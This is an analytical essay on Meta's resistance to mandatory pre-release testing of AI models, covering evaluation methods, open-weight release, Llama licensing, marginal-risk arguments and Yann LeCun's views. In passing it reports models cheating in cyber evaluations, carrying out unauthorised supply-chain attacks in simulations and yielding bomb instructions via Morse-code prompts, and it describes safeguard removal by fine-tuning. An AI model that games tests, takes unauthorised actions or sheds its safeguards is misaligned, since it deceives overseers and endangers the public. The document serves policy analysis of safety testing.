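# Meta's opposition to binding pre-release evaluation of AI models in the United States and Europe

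## What binding pre-release evaluation means

Pre-release evaluation is the testing of an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it to users. It is binding when a law requires it and backs the requirement with a penalty or a power to stop the release. So far, outside testing has relied largely on voluntary agreements. Under such agreements, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. Since then, lawmakers in California, the European Union and the US Congress have tried to turn parts of the practice into law, and Meta has opposed or declined most of those attempts.

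### What a test measures

Evaluators begin with a particular harm, such as breaking into a company's computer network. They write tasks that a person causing that harm would have to complete, give the model the tools that person would use, run it on each task several times and count the successes. The developer then compares the score with a limit. Many large developers set their limits in a safety framework, which is a set of published rules on which risks the company tests for and which results would stop a release.

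The capture-the-flag exercise is about the simplest case. Evaluators hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a computer system that has a weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Scoring needs no judgement, because the model either returns the right string or fails to. AISI ran such exercises in April 2026 on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which solved 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI also set it a much longer exercise, a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders and no security monitoring, so the result doesn't show how the model would fare against a company that had them.

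Other tests involve people. In a 2024 review of its first year, AISI described giving an AI model to novices or computer science undergraduates and measuring whether it helped them with potentially harmful tasks. If a comparison group uses an ordinary search engine instead, the difference between the groups' results roughly indicates marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

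Capture-the-flag exercises and studies of this kind measure what a model can do, or can help someone do. Evaluators also test propensity, meaning how readily a model does harmful things when nobody has asked for them. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install.)

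A test that finds a harmful capability is stronger evidence than a test that finds none. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI safety researchers, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a model that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers found only after the model's release. Measured ability also depends on how much computing power evaluators let the model use. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps changed the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that models could solve. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI says that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Opponents of a legal duty can reasonably question the value of mandating such immature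 tests, but that immaturity is a poor reason to accept a developer's own clean result without checking it.

### Who tests, when, and under what compulsion

Public debate about testing often conflates three questions: who does the testing, whether it must finish before release, and whether the law requires it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for an AI treaty, lists developers, private outside bodies and public bodies as possible evaluators. Developers know their own models best, and some say this helps them draw out a model's full abilities, for instance by writing better prompts. They also have a conflict of interest when a bad result would delay a product. The usual remedy is external evaluation, in which people outside the company test the model itself. Private groups such as Apollo Research and METR do this, as do AISI and the US Center for AI Standards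 and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models by agreement with developers. There is some evidence that external evaluation helps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release.

How much an external evaluator can find depends on the access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The paper sorts access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, but they learn almost nothing else. At the highest, they can examine the model's inner workings and have comprehensive information about it. The term "external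 evaluation" covers both three days of testing through a chat window and two months of work by a government team that can examine the model's inner workings. A law that requires external evaluation without specifying access may therefore produce evaluations that reveal very little.

The British government says in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that AISI tests leading systems both before and after deployment. Testing after release can still find weaknesses for the developer to fix, but by then users, including any malicious ones, have the model. A rule may also require testing to start before release without requiring it to finish by then, which in a hurried launch could amount to testing afterwards.

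Binding evaluation must also be compulsory, and AISI's early work shows that testing can be serious without being so. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, described AISI as an independent evaluator that tested models before deployment and kept its detailed methods confidential so that nobody could game them. But AISI was not a regulator. It offered its results as early warnings, and the developer still decided whether to release the model.

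A law can be strict about some parts of evaluation and lax about others, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose one country requires every developer to test, before release, whether its models can help with biological weapons, and fines violators a tenth of their yearly revenue. That law is strict on timing and penalties, but nobody outside the company examines the model. A second country gives a state laboratory the legal right to test any model with full access, starting on the day of launch. Developers there cannot refuse the test, but they can release a model before the laboratory tests it.

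A third country might have no law on the subject, but all its large developers might give their models to a university laboratory two months before release and wait for its verdict. Legally, this country would be the laxest of the three, yet its models might get the most thorough testing before release. But if a developer decided to skip the laboratory, nobody could stop it or fine it.

A final case, which is harder to classify, is a state law that requires each developer to publish a safety framework and fines any developer that departs from its own. A developer whose framework promises external evaluation before release must then carry it out or be fined, while a rival whose framework promises only internal tests has no such duty. The law is binding, but the developers write much of what it requires of them. A politician could call it mandatory safety testing and a critic could call it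 self-regulation, both with some justification.

### Audits of a company and evaluations of a model

The word "audit" also causes confusion. In a third-party audit, an outsider checks whether a company follows safety rules set by law or by the company itself. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run five tests for biological-weapons risk before each release and to have a named executive sign off. The auditor reads the logs, interviews the staff, finds records of five tests and a signature, and reports that the developer followed its framework. That report would be accurate even if the tests were weak and the auditor never tested the model.

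An external evaluator who tested the same model for an afternoon might discover that it gives dangerous help, but would learn nothing about whether the company protects the model from theft or whether its managers would act on a bad result.

Some writers use "audit" more broadly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* uses "audits of models" to mean evaluations. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors both to verify a company's safety claims and to evaluate its systems and practices, with deep access to information that the company does not publish. They argue for examining the whole company because a model can do harm even when the developer only uses it internally, so even rigorous tests of individual models miss part of the risk. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Depending on its wording,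 an audit clause in a bill could therefore mean a check of paperwork or something more searching than any external evaluation that exists today.

Brundage and colleagues limit their scheme mainly to models that developers keep on their own machines. They note that models anyone can download raise different problems.

### Weights, and the quarrel over "open source"

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, usually by training it further on new examples. A derivative model is one that someone makes by further training or altering another developer's released model. For example, a hospital might train a released model on its own discharge letters to make it better at writing them, and somebody else might train the same model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

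Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Meta has made both kinds. Its Llama models are open-weight, while Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a hosted model, available through the company's API and its coding product, Muse Code.

Hosted and open-weight models differ most in what the developer can do after discovering a problem. With a hosted model, it can look for misuse, improve the safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, because users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them unmonitored on private machines. But AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from August 2025, also credits open-weight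 models with making AI more transparent, letting many more people look for flaws and making the market less concentrated. Users also gain a tool that no supplier can alter or discontinue.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were roughly as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

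Meta has usually called Llama "open source", a description that has annoyed people who work on open-source software for years. The non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains the definition that much of the software industry uses, under which a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of use. The licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, forbade using the model to train other language models and required special permission from Meta for any product with more than 700 million monthly users, as Tech Newsday reported in *Meta's Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023). The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* welcomed the wider access but said that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The Register's *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) called the model ultimately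 proprietary. Meta later rewrote the licence for the Llama 3 models, but the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* found that the new terms also failed the definition.

These restrictions matter little to a hospital or a small start-up, which will never have 700 million users and can download the model, change it and build a product on it without paying. They affect Meta's largest rivals and, under the Llama 2 terms, anyone who wanted to use the model to build a competing one. Calling a model "open source" still has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its requirements. "Open-weight" is the safer term because it describes only what people can download and implies nothing about the licence.

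### Meta and the people who speak for it

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the $64.6 billion in revenue that Meta (2026) reported for the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 98 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). The rest comes from sources such as paid WhatsApp messaging, subscriptions and headsets, which PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025) listed a year earlier. With that income, Meta could afford to give Llama away, and it had commercial reasons to do so. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, has been the main public advocate of that policy, though Muse Wonder, which he now calls "our first frontier model", is hosted. Joel Kaplan, the chief global affairs officer, has been his top adviser in Washington for more than 15 years. Kaplan will leave in 2027,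 as Allen (2026) reported in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*, and the company's president, Dina Powell McCormick, and its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, will take on policy duties. Rob Sherman, a vice-president for policy, put Meta's objections to California's SB 1047 in writing in 2024. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. He often argued against AI regulation in his own name, so his statements are not always evidence of Meta's views.

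## How releasing weights changes what a testing duty costs

### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta released its first Llama model to researchers early in 2023 and Llama 2 to the public that July. Zuckerberg's best-known defence of releasing models openly is an open letter from July 2024, which he published with the Llama 3.1 models while California's legislature was considering SB 1047. In it, he argues that open models are good for developers, Meta and the world. His remarks to investors are narrower and probably a better guide to Meta's motives, since investors wanted to know what the company got for its money.

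Meta could give its models away partly because it did not sell them. On an April 2023 call, reproduced in Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), Zuckerberg contrasted Meta, which makes its money from advertising, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud computing and have a reason to keep the software behind it to themselves. According to the 2024 letter, selling access to models was not Meta's business either, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed rival's. That became less true in July 2026, when Meta turned its Llama API into a broader "Meta Model API", according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), though advertising still pays for nearly everything.

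Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor. In the letter, he complains that Apple's rules limit what Meta can offer on an iPhone. If a few closed companies had owned all the best models, Meta might again have had to build its products on technology whose owner could change the terms.

Meta also benefits from outsiders' unpaid work. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), Zuckerberg told investors that scrutiny from outside developers makes open software safer and cheaper to run. If other companies build on Llama, Meta can more easily use their innovations in its own products. It can also hire researchers more easily, because they like to work on systems that many people will use. In October 2024, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), he said that the more widely the industry adopted Llama, the more its improvements would "flow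 back to all of our products". The Open Compute Project, through which Meta shares its designs for data-centre hardware, was a precedent. Other companies adopted the designs, and the equipment became cheaper for Meta too, saving it billions of dollars according to the 2024 letter.

Zuckerberg thought Meta gave up little by releasing model weights. He told investors in February 2024 that other open models would exist anyway, and that Meta's real advantages were its data and its products. By July 2025 he had qualified this view, saying on a call (Meta, 2025) that some new models were too big for most people to run, so sharing them might mainly help competitors, and that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

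All these benefits depend on many other companies adopting Meta's models. A few weeks of testing before release would delay the benefits only slightly, but a law that made someone liable for every altered copy could deter those companies from adopting the models.

### What the Llama licence keeps back

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets most people use, copy, change and redistribute the model for free. The main exception, kept from Llama 2, is for companies that had more than 700 million users in the month before the model's release. They must ask Meta for permission, which it can refuse for any reason. A start-up that passes the limit later keeps its rights.

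Meta has dropped Llama 2's ban on using the model to train other language models. Under the Llama 3.2 terms, anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama or its outputs must start the new model's name with "Llama". Users must also follow an acceptable use policy. The terms for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 give people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. They may still use products that others build with those models. The Decoder reported that Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act for the Llama 4 restriction.

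The clauses on responsibility matter more for a testing law. Users own whatever changes they make to Llama 3.2. They take the model "as is", accept the risks of using it, and must cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over what they did with it. If they break the terms, Meta can end the licence, and they must then delete the model. This is a little like a hosted developer's power to cut off a customer, but it relies on the user to delete the model, which a hospital would do and a criminal with a copy on a private machine would not.

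Meta has since released a model without keeping even that nominal power. Muse Glimmer, a fairly small model released in August 2026, uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no user limit or acceptable-use policy. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calling the new licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". But Apache 2.0's copyright permission is irrevocable, so Meta cannot withdraw the model from somebody who uses it to do harm.

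### Four duties and two kinds of developer

Proposals for AI safety laws rarely require only testing. They may also require a developer to take responsibility for derivative models, keep the ability to shut its model down, and report and fix problems that appear after release. Each of these duties places a different burden on a developer that releases its model's weights than on one that hosts its model.

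A hosted developer can test its model together with its safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, account monitoring and the power to ban users. Meta (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, reached the "high risk" threshold in the company's safety framework without safeguards. With several layers of safeguards in place, Meta judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower" and released the model. An open-weight developer cannot rely on most of those layers. It can publish a filter along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model privately can leave the filter off. The developer therefore needs to test the model without safeguards and, to be thorough, deliberately altered versions too.

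A bad test result also leaves an open-weight developer with fewer choices. A hosted developer can add a safeguard, or start with a few trusted customers and monitor how they use the model. An open-weight developer must change the model itself, host it instead of releasing the weights, or cancel the release. Open weights do make testing cheaper in one respect, because released weights never change, while a hosted developer may alter its model every few weeks. If a law required new tests after every substantial change, the hosted developer would have to test far more often.

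Developers that host their models and developers that release weights differ most in what they can know about the derivative models they might be held responsible for. If a hosted developer lets customers train its model further, the training happens on its own servers, so it can inspect the customer's examples, refuse the job, and delete the result later. Meta does not know who has altered Llama, or how. If a law made Meta liable for anything anyone did with an altered Llama, the company could not work out how much liability it was taking on, however much testing it did, and the prudent course would be to stop releasing weights.

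A law could limit a testing duty to changes to a released model that its developer can reasonably foresee. Removing a model's refusals is foreseeable, since people do it to almost every popular open-weight model. The original developer is harder to blame when someone spends heavily on further training to create a new ability, and at some point the person who did that training becomes the developer. California's SB 1047 tried to set that point based on the computing power and money that went into the later training. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a developer can plan around it.

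A duty to be able to shut a model down costs a developer that hosts its own model almost nothing until it has to do so, because it controls the servers (unless someone has stolen the weights). For an open-weight developer, the cost depends on which copies the law covers. If the law covers only the copies the developer runs itself, compliance is just as cheap, but the duty achieves little once others have downloaded the model. If it covers every copy in the world, no open-weight developer can comply, so the law effectively bans open weights.

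The last duty has two parts, reporting later problems and fixing them. A developer has to find a problem before it can report it. A developer that hosts its model can search its logs for misuse, while an open-weight developer often learns of a problem when a journalist or researcher does. However, the open-weight developer gets help that the hosting developer lacks, because outsiders can examine the model's internals and publish the flaws they find.

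A model is harder to fix after release if its weights are public. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found that developers who host their models can counter people who get around the safeguards, for example by screening what users send. It concluded that these measures do not work reliably once the weights are widely available. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one stays in circulation.

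In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg compares Llama with Linux, the open-source operating system, and argues that public scrutiny makes open software more secure. The comparison holds for flaws that hurt the user, since a company that runs Linux wants the latest security patch to keep attackers out of its computers. It fails for misuse, because a user who wants to do harm has every reason to keep the unpatched version.

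The difference in cost is largest for the clauses on derivative models and shutdown, and in both cases most of it comes from broad wording. An open-weight developer can have good reasons to oppose those clauses but no comparable objection to a test before release.

### Why open weights may need more testing

People who want binding tests cite the same facts as reasons to require them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern open-weight models, points out that developers cannot recall released weights. Removing a model's safeguards is already routine and takes little money or expertise. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, carries thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

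Suppose two developers each overlook the same dangerous ability. The one that hosts its model discovers the mistake a month after launch, blocks the relevant requests that afternoon, and checks its logs to see who made them. The one that released its weights discovers the mistake on the same day and can publish a warning, but the warning would also alert malicious users to what the model they have already downloaded can do. Because the open-weight developer has no good way to correct the mistake after release, nearly everything it can do to prevent misuse has to happen before. On this view, the same features that make an open-weight developer's duties expensive also make its pre-release test valuable.

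I find no flaw in that inference as far as it goes, but it leaves two things open.

Tests can miss a dangerous ability, as the Morse code example showed, and they can also raise false alarms. When a false alarm blocks an open release, the public loses the outside scrutiny, cheap tools and competition that the release would have brought. An irreversible decision warrants more care, but applying poor tests more carefully may only add delay.

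Irreversibility is a reason to test, but a company could accept that and test voluntarily. The case for a legal duty also depends on developers testing too little when left to themselves. The Llama licence lends some support to that premise, because it passes the risks of use to the user, and the victim of an anonymous attacker may have nobody to sue. If a Llama model helped with a serious attack, Meta would be embarrassed, but strangers would suffer most of the harm. Economists would expect a company in that position to spend less on prevention than the public would want.

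### Testing a model for what others could make of it

In August 2025, OpenAI showed one way to limit the seemingly open-ended task of testing for later alterations when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model dangerous before releasing them.

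The OpenAI team first criticized how developers had estimated harm in earlier releases, citing the papers on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 models. Those developers reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is little evidence of how a version that someone has altered would behave. The OpenAI team instead imagined an adversary who understands machine learning, can collect specialist material and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team then played that adversary, using OpenAI's own best training methods.

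The team made one version of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. It trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. It compared them with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, and, for biology, with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety framework treats a model as significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

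The released model refused to answer a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, so it scored zero. After the extra training, it beat the human experts' baseline, which a developer that tested only the released version would have missed.

The other biology results were less alarming. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally more capable than the other open-weight models, though usually by a small margin.

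The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. After the team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, its score on professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. None of the models succeeded without hints in simulated networks, where an attacker must chain many steps together. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too early, which more hacking practice did not fix.

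Outsiders had a limited part in this. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests jointly with OpenAI. On average the altered model did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. SecureBio and METR also commented on the study. But according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group made the formal judgement. It reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, even after this training. OpenAI then decided to release the model, and no outsider had the power to stop it.

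Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have missed something. They used a fairly small set of training material and simple tools, and they did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Future attacks are a harder problem, because the weights will still be available in two years, when attackers may have better methods and cheaper computing. Testers in August 2025 therefore have to estimate what people will be able to do in August 2027.

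The study nevertheless helps estimate what such a test would cost. To imitate the same adversary, a developer would need a computing budget in the millions of dollars and staff with the expertise to use it. A university laboratory could not afford this, but Meta told investors in July 2025 that it expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion that year. Cost is therefore a weak argument for exempting Meta, though a good one for exempting small developers.

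Meta chose a narrower test for Code World Model, an open-weight programming model that it released in 2025. In its preparedness report, Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test malicious retraining. It found the model weaker than other open-weight models and inferred that release was safe. The omission matters less if the rival models are just as easy to alter, since an attacker would choose the strongest of them anyway. This defence depends on how far one accepts the argument that a release should be judged by its marginal risk.

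### Marginal risk

The argument is that a release does harm only if it lets people do something they otherwise could not, or makes it easier. If an equally capable model is already available to download, blocking a new one prevents no harm and deprives honest users of its benefits. A regulator should therefore leave a release alone if it adds very little to existing risks. NTIA took a similar view in July 2024, when it advised the US government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now.

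The result of an evaluation depends heavily on what the model is compared with. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg suggested starting from what people can quickly find with a search engine. OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with other models. A model might offer much more than a search engine but nothing beyond the best open-weight model, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about it. Hosted models are a doubtful baseline because their developers can refuse requests and ban users, so an attacker cannot use them as freely as a downloaded model.

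The gpt-oss study is good evidence that some releases add little risk. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The study probably underestimated the rival models, because the team gave them no malicious training of their own. In a more recent case, Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF* page reports that Google's open-weight Gemma4-31B beat Muse Glimmer on three tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, by 50.6 per cent to 41.5 on one of them. An attacker looking for help with biology would have little reason to choose Meta's model. The evidence on other risks is thinner, because Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for hacking and loss of control from the fact that it is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0.

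The main objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose a regulator allows any open release that scores no more than three points above the best existing open-weight model on some test of dangerous knowledge. Ten developers then release models in turn, each scoring two points higher than the last. All ten pass, and the best open model is now 20 points above where it started. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own result. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of modest releases could make open-weight models dangerous without anyone having decided to allow it. They also expect that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach "High".

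That warning has since become more pressing. In August 2025 no model in OpenAI's study could get through a simulated network unaided. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, was taking over AISI's simulated corporate network in some attempts, and the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones at hacking. Opponents of strict rules can therefore say that blocking one open release would gain only a few months. Supporters can reply that a few months are useful if defenders use them to repair the weaknesses that the next model will find.

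The argument also fits poorly with Meta's commercial aims. It works best when people can already download a better model, which is not the case for the developer of the best open-weight model. Zuckerberg told investors in 2024 that he saw mostly advantages in being "the open source leader", and by July of that year Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals in speed and accuracy, as Fortune (2024) reported.

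The marginal risk argument also does not remove the need for a test, because a developer can show that its model adds little risk only by measuring the model and its rivals before release. Marginal risk is a reason to set the threshold for stopping a release at one level rather than another. A binding law could adopt it as the standard and still require the measurement.

Meta may soon have a harder release to justify than Glimmer. In August 2026 it said it would release an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. The previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards. If the open version is as capable, Meta will have to show either that it has made the weights themselves safe enough or that other people's models already offer the same help, because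 the safeguards on its servers will not cover downloaded copies.

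## Yann LeCun's case against regulating research and development, 2021 to 2025

LeCun thought that the law should regulate the use of AI models but not their development. This objection was more basic than the marginal risk argument, which is about where a law should set its threshold. He made his case in interviews, in evidence to the US Senate and in many posts on X, from 2021 until he left Meta at the end of 2025.

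LeCun spoke for Meta on only some of these occasions. He gave his written evidence to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), as the company's chief AI scientist, and used phrases such as "At Meta, we believe". He also wrote that his work at Meta did not involve developing products or policies, although he advised the company on AI strategy. His posts on SB 1047 were personal. Meta stated its own position in letters telling California's lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" (The Markup, 2024).

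LeCun was milder when he spoke for the company. In his testimony he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. He also praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and other developers had made to the White House. A month later he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive.

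### Regulating uses instead of models

In 2021, soon after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, LeCun told the news agency AFP that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*. He was sceptical of the proposal, though less so than Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who called it a disaster. The official position of Facebook, as Meta was then called, was similar to LeCun's. It agreed with the Commission that rules should cover only the riskiest uses of AI, and it wanted companies to assess those risks themselves, as they already did under EU data protection law.

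By 2023 LeCun's position had shifted slightly. The Decoder reported that he accepted regulation of products but not of research and development. His 2021 position would rule out a duty to test a general-purpose model, because such a model is not an application. The 2023 position seems to allow a test when a company is about to sell or publish a model, because by most definitions the model is then a product.

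The case for regulating applications assumes that harm depends mainly on how people use a model, and that the authorities can find whoever is using it. Both assumptions hold for a hospital that uses a model to read X-rays. A medical regulator understands the harm a missed tumour can do, can demand evidence of accuracy, and can order the hospital to stop using the model. A person who uses the same model to caption holiday photographs does not need to provide that evidence. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the same distinction when he opposed SB 1047 in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*.

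The second assumption fails when the user is a criminal, because somebody who downloads a model to attack a water company does not tell a regulator first. The attack is already illegal, but that helps little if the police can't identify the attacker. In an article supporting SB 1047, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, described an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography (Bengio, 2024, *Yoshua Bengio*). The developer's terms forbade this, but the developer could no longer take the model back.

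Testing the model itself is also more practical, because any dangerous ability it has may carry over to every product built on it, and one test by the developer costs less than a thousand by its customers. LeCun's distinction is still useful for harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair hiring decisions, which a laboratory would struggle to assess before anyone has built the hiring tool. It is much less useful for the attacks that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

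### Were the models too limited to be dangerous?

LeCun also thought that existing models were too weak to justify rules on catastrophic risk. In his Senate testimony, he said that language models had limited ability to reason, and pointed out that a child easily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher while no domestic robot could. In the Financial Times interview that October, he compared regulating AI at that stage with hindering the early internet, according to Gizmodo. In a 2024 post reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he said that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for "a system smarter than a house cat" before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people.

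He applied this view to SB 1047 on 11 September 2024. The day before, Hinton had endorsed a letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California's governor to sign the bill. LeCun replied that many of its supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, VentureBeat reported. He attributed this to inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and overestimates of their employers' lead.

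That does not describe Hinton, who had left Google the previous year to speak more freely about the risks, or Bengio, a university professor, though it may describe some young engineers at OpenAI. Hinton and Bengio had already signed another letter with Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. According to TIME, it called the risks "probable and significant enough to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary". Eminent researchers can be wrong about AI, and at least one of the three Turing Award winners had to be, since LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio about the risks.

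LeCun's technical argument deserves more attention than his account of his opponents' psychology. He set it out at length in a conversation with James Manyika, a Google executive, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He says that an intelligent system needs a "world model", which predicts what will happen next given the present state of the world and a possible action. With a world model, a system can compare possible actions and plan in a situation it has never met. A pure language model produces text one piece at a time without that kind of search. Developers can train it on common questions, but some unusual ones always remain, and a model that had seemed brilliant can suddenly answer those with nonsense.

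Even if all of this is right, it supports LeCun's conclusion about regulation only if a system needs something like general human or animal intelligence before it can help to cause a catastrophe. The employees' letter was about easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A language model can be useful for those without being able to load a dishwasher or understanding the physical world as well as a cat does.

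Events since then have counted against LeCun's position on hacking. Claude Mythos Preview's takeovers of AISI's simulated network in April 2026 were one sign of this. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun has since allowed for part of this. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Breaking into computers is largely a software problem, so that exception covers one of the two dangers in the employees' letter.

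The evidence on biological weapons is less clear, and OpenAI's gpt-oss study gives some support to LeCun's scepticism at the time.

It was reasonable to call regulation "too early" for the models on sale in 2023, and probably for those on sale in September 2024. But this was a weaker reason to reject a law than it sounds. In June 2024 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME that SB 1047's thresholds would not yet cover any existing system. So if the bill was premature, its testing requirements would have placed little burden on developers until stronger models arrived.

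Legislatures are also slow. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, four years after the Commission proposed the law. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which LeCun said that human-level AI might arrive within five to ten years, probably through a different kind of system. On that timetable, a government that waited for the new system before starting to legislate could easily be late. LeCun also acknowledged in his testimony that the success of language models had surprised people in the field, including him. That is a good reason to measure what each new model can do instead of relying on forecasts, including his and Hinton's.

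### The jet engine comparison

LeCun's favourite comparison is with jet engines. According to TechSpot, he told reporters in June 2023 that asking how to make advanced AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered because the turbojet had not been invented, but engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. In the 2024 post he changed the date to 1925 and imagined someone demanding urgent safety work on passenger jets that could cross oceans.

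LeCun argues that engineers make a technology safe by building it, seeing how it fails and correcting the design, which they cannot do with a machine that nobody has designed. He accepts that mistakes may hurt some people, as they did with cars and aeroplanes, but he does not think they will wipe out humanity.

This argument has some force when applied to superintelligence, because detailed rules for a machine of unknown design would probably be the wrong ones. Pre-release evaluation, however, applies to a model that a company has already trained. The equivalent in aviation is a finished engine on the test stand that its manufacturer wants to sell to airlines.

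In the United States, a new airliner engine design needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it carries passengers. The manufacturer must show, among other things, that the engine can cope with sucking in birds and that its casing will contain a broken fan blade. The agency certifies the engine separately from the aircraft. Aviation law therefore covers the technology as well as its applications, which makes jets an awkward example for someone who wants to regulate only applications.

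Bengio used aerospace, pharmaceuticals and food safety as examples to argue that companies should not "grade their own homework". The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, helped to arrange the article. The bill would not have fully met Bengio's standard, because by his own account it relied on developers to assess their own risks. But it would have made their tests a legal obligation rather than a voluntary promise.

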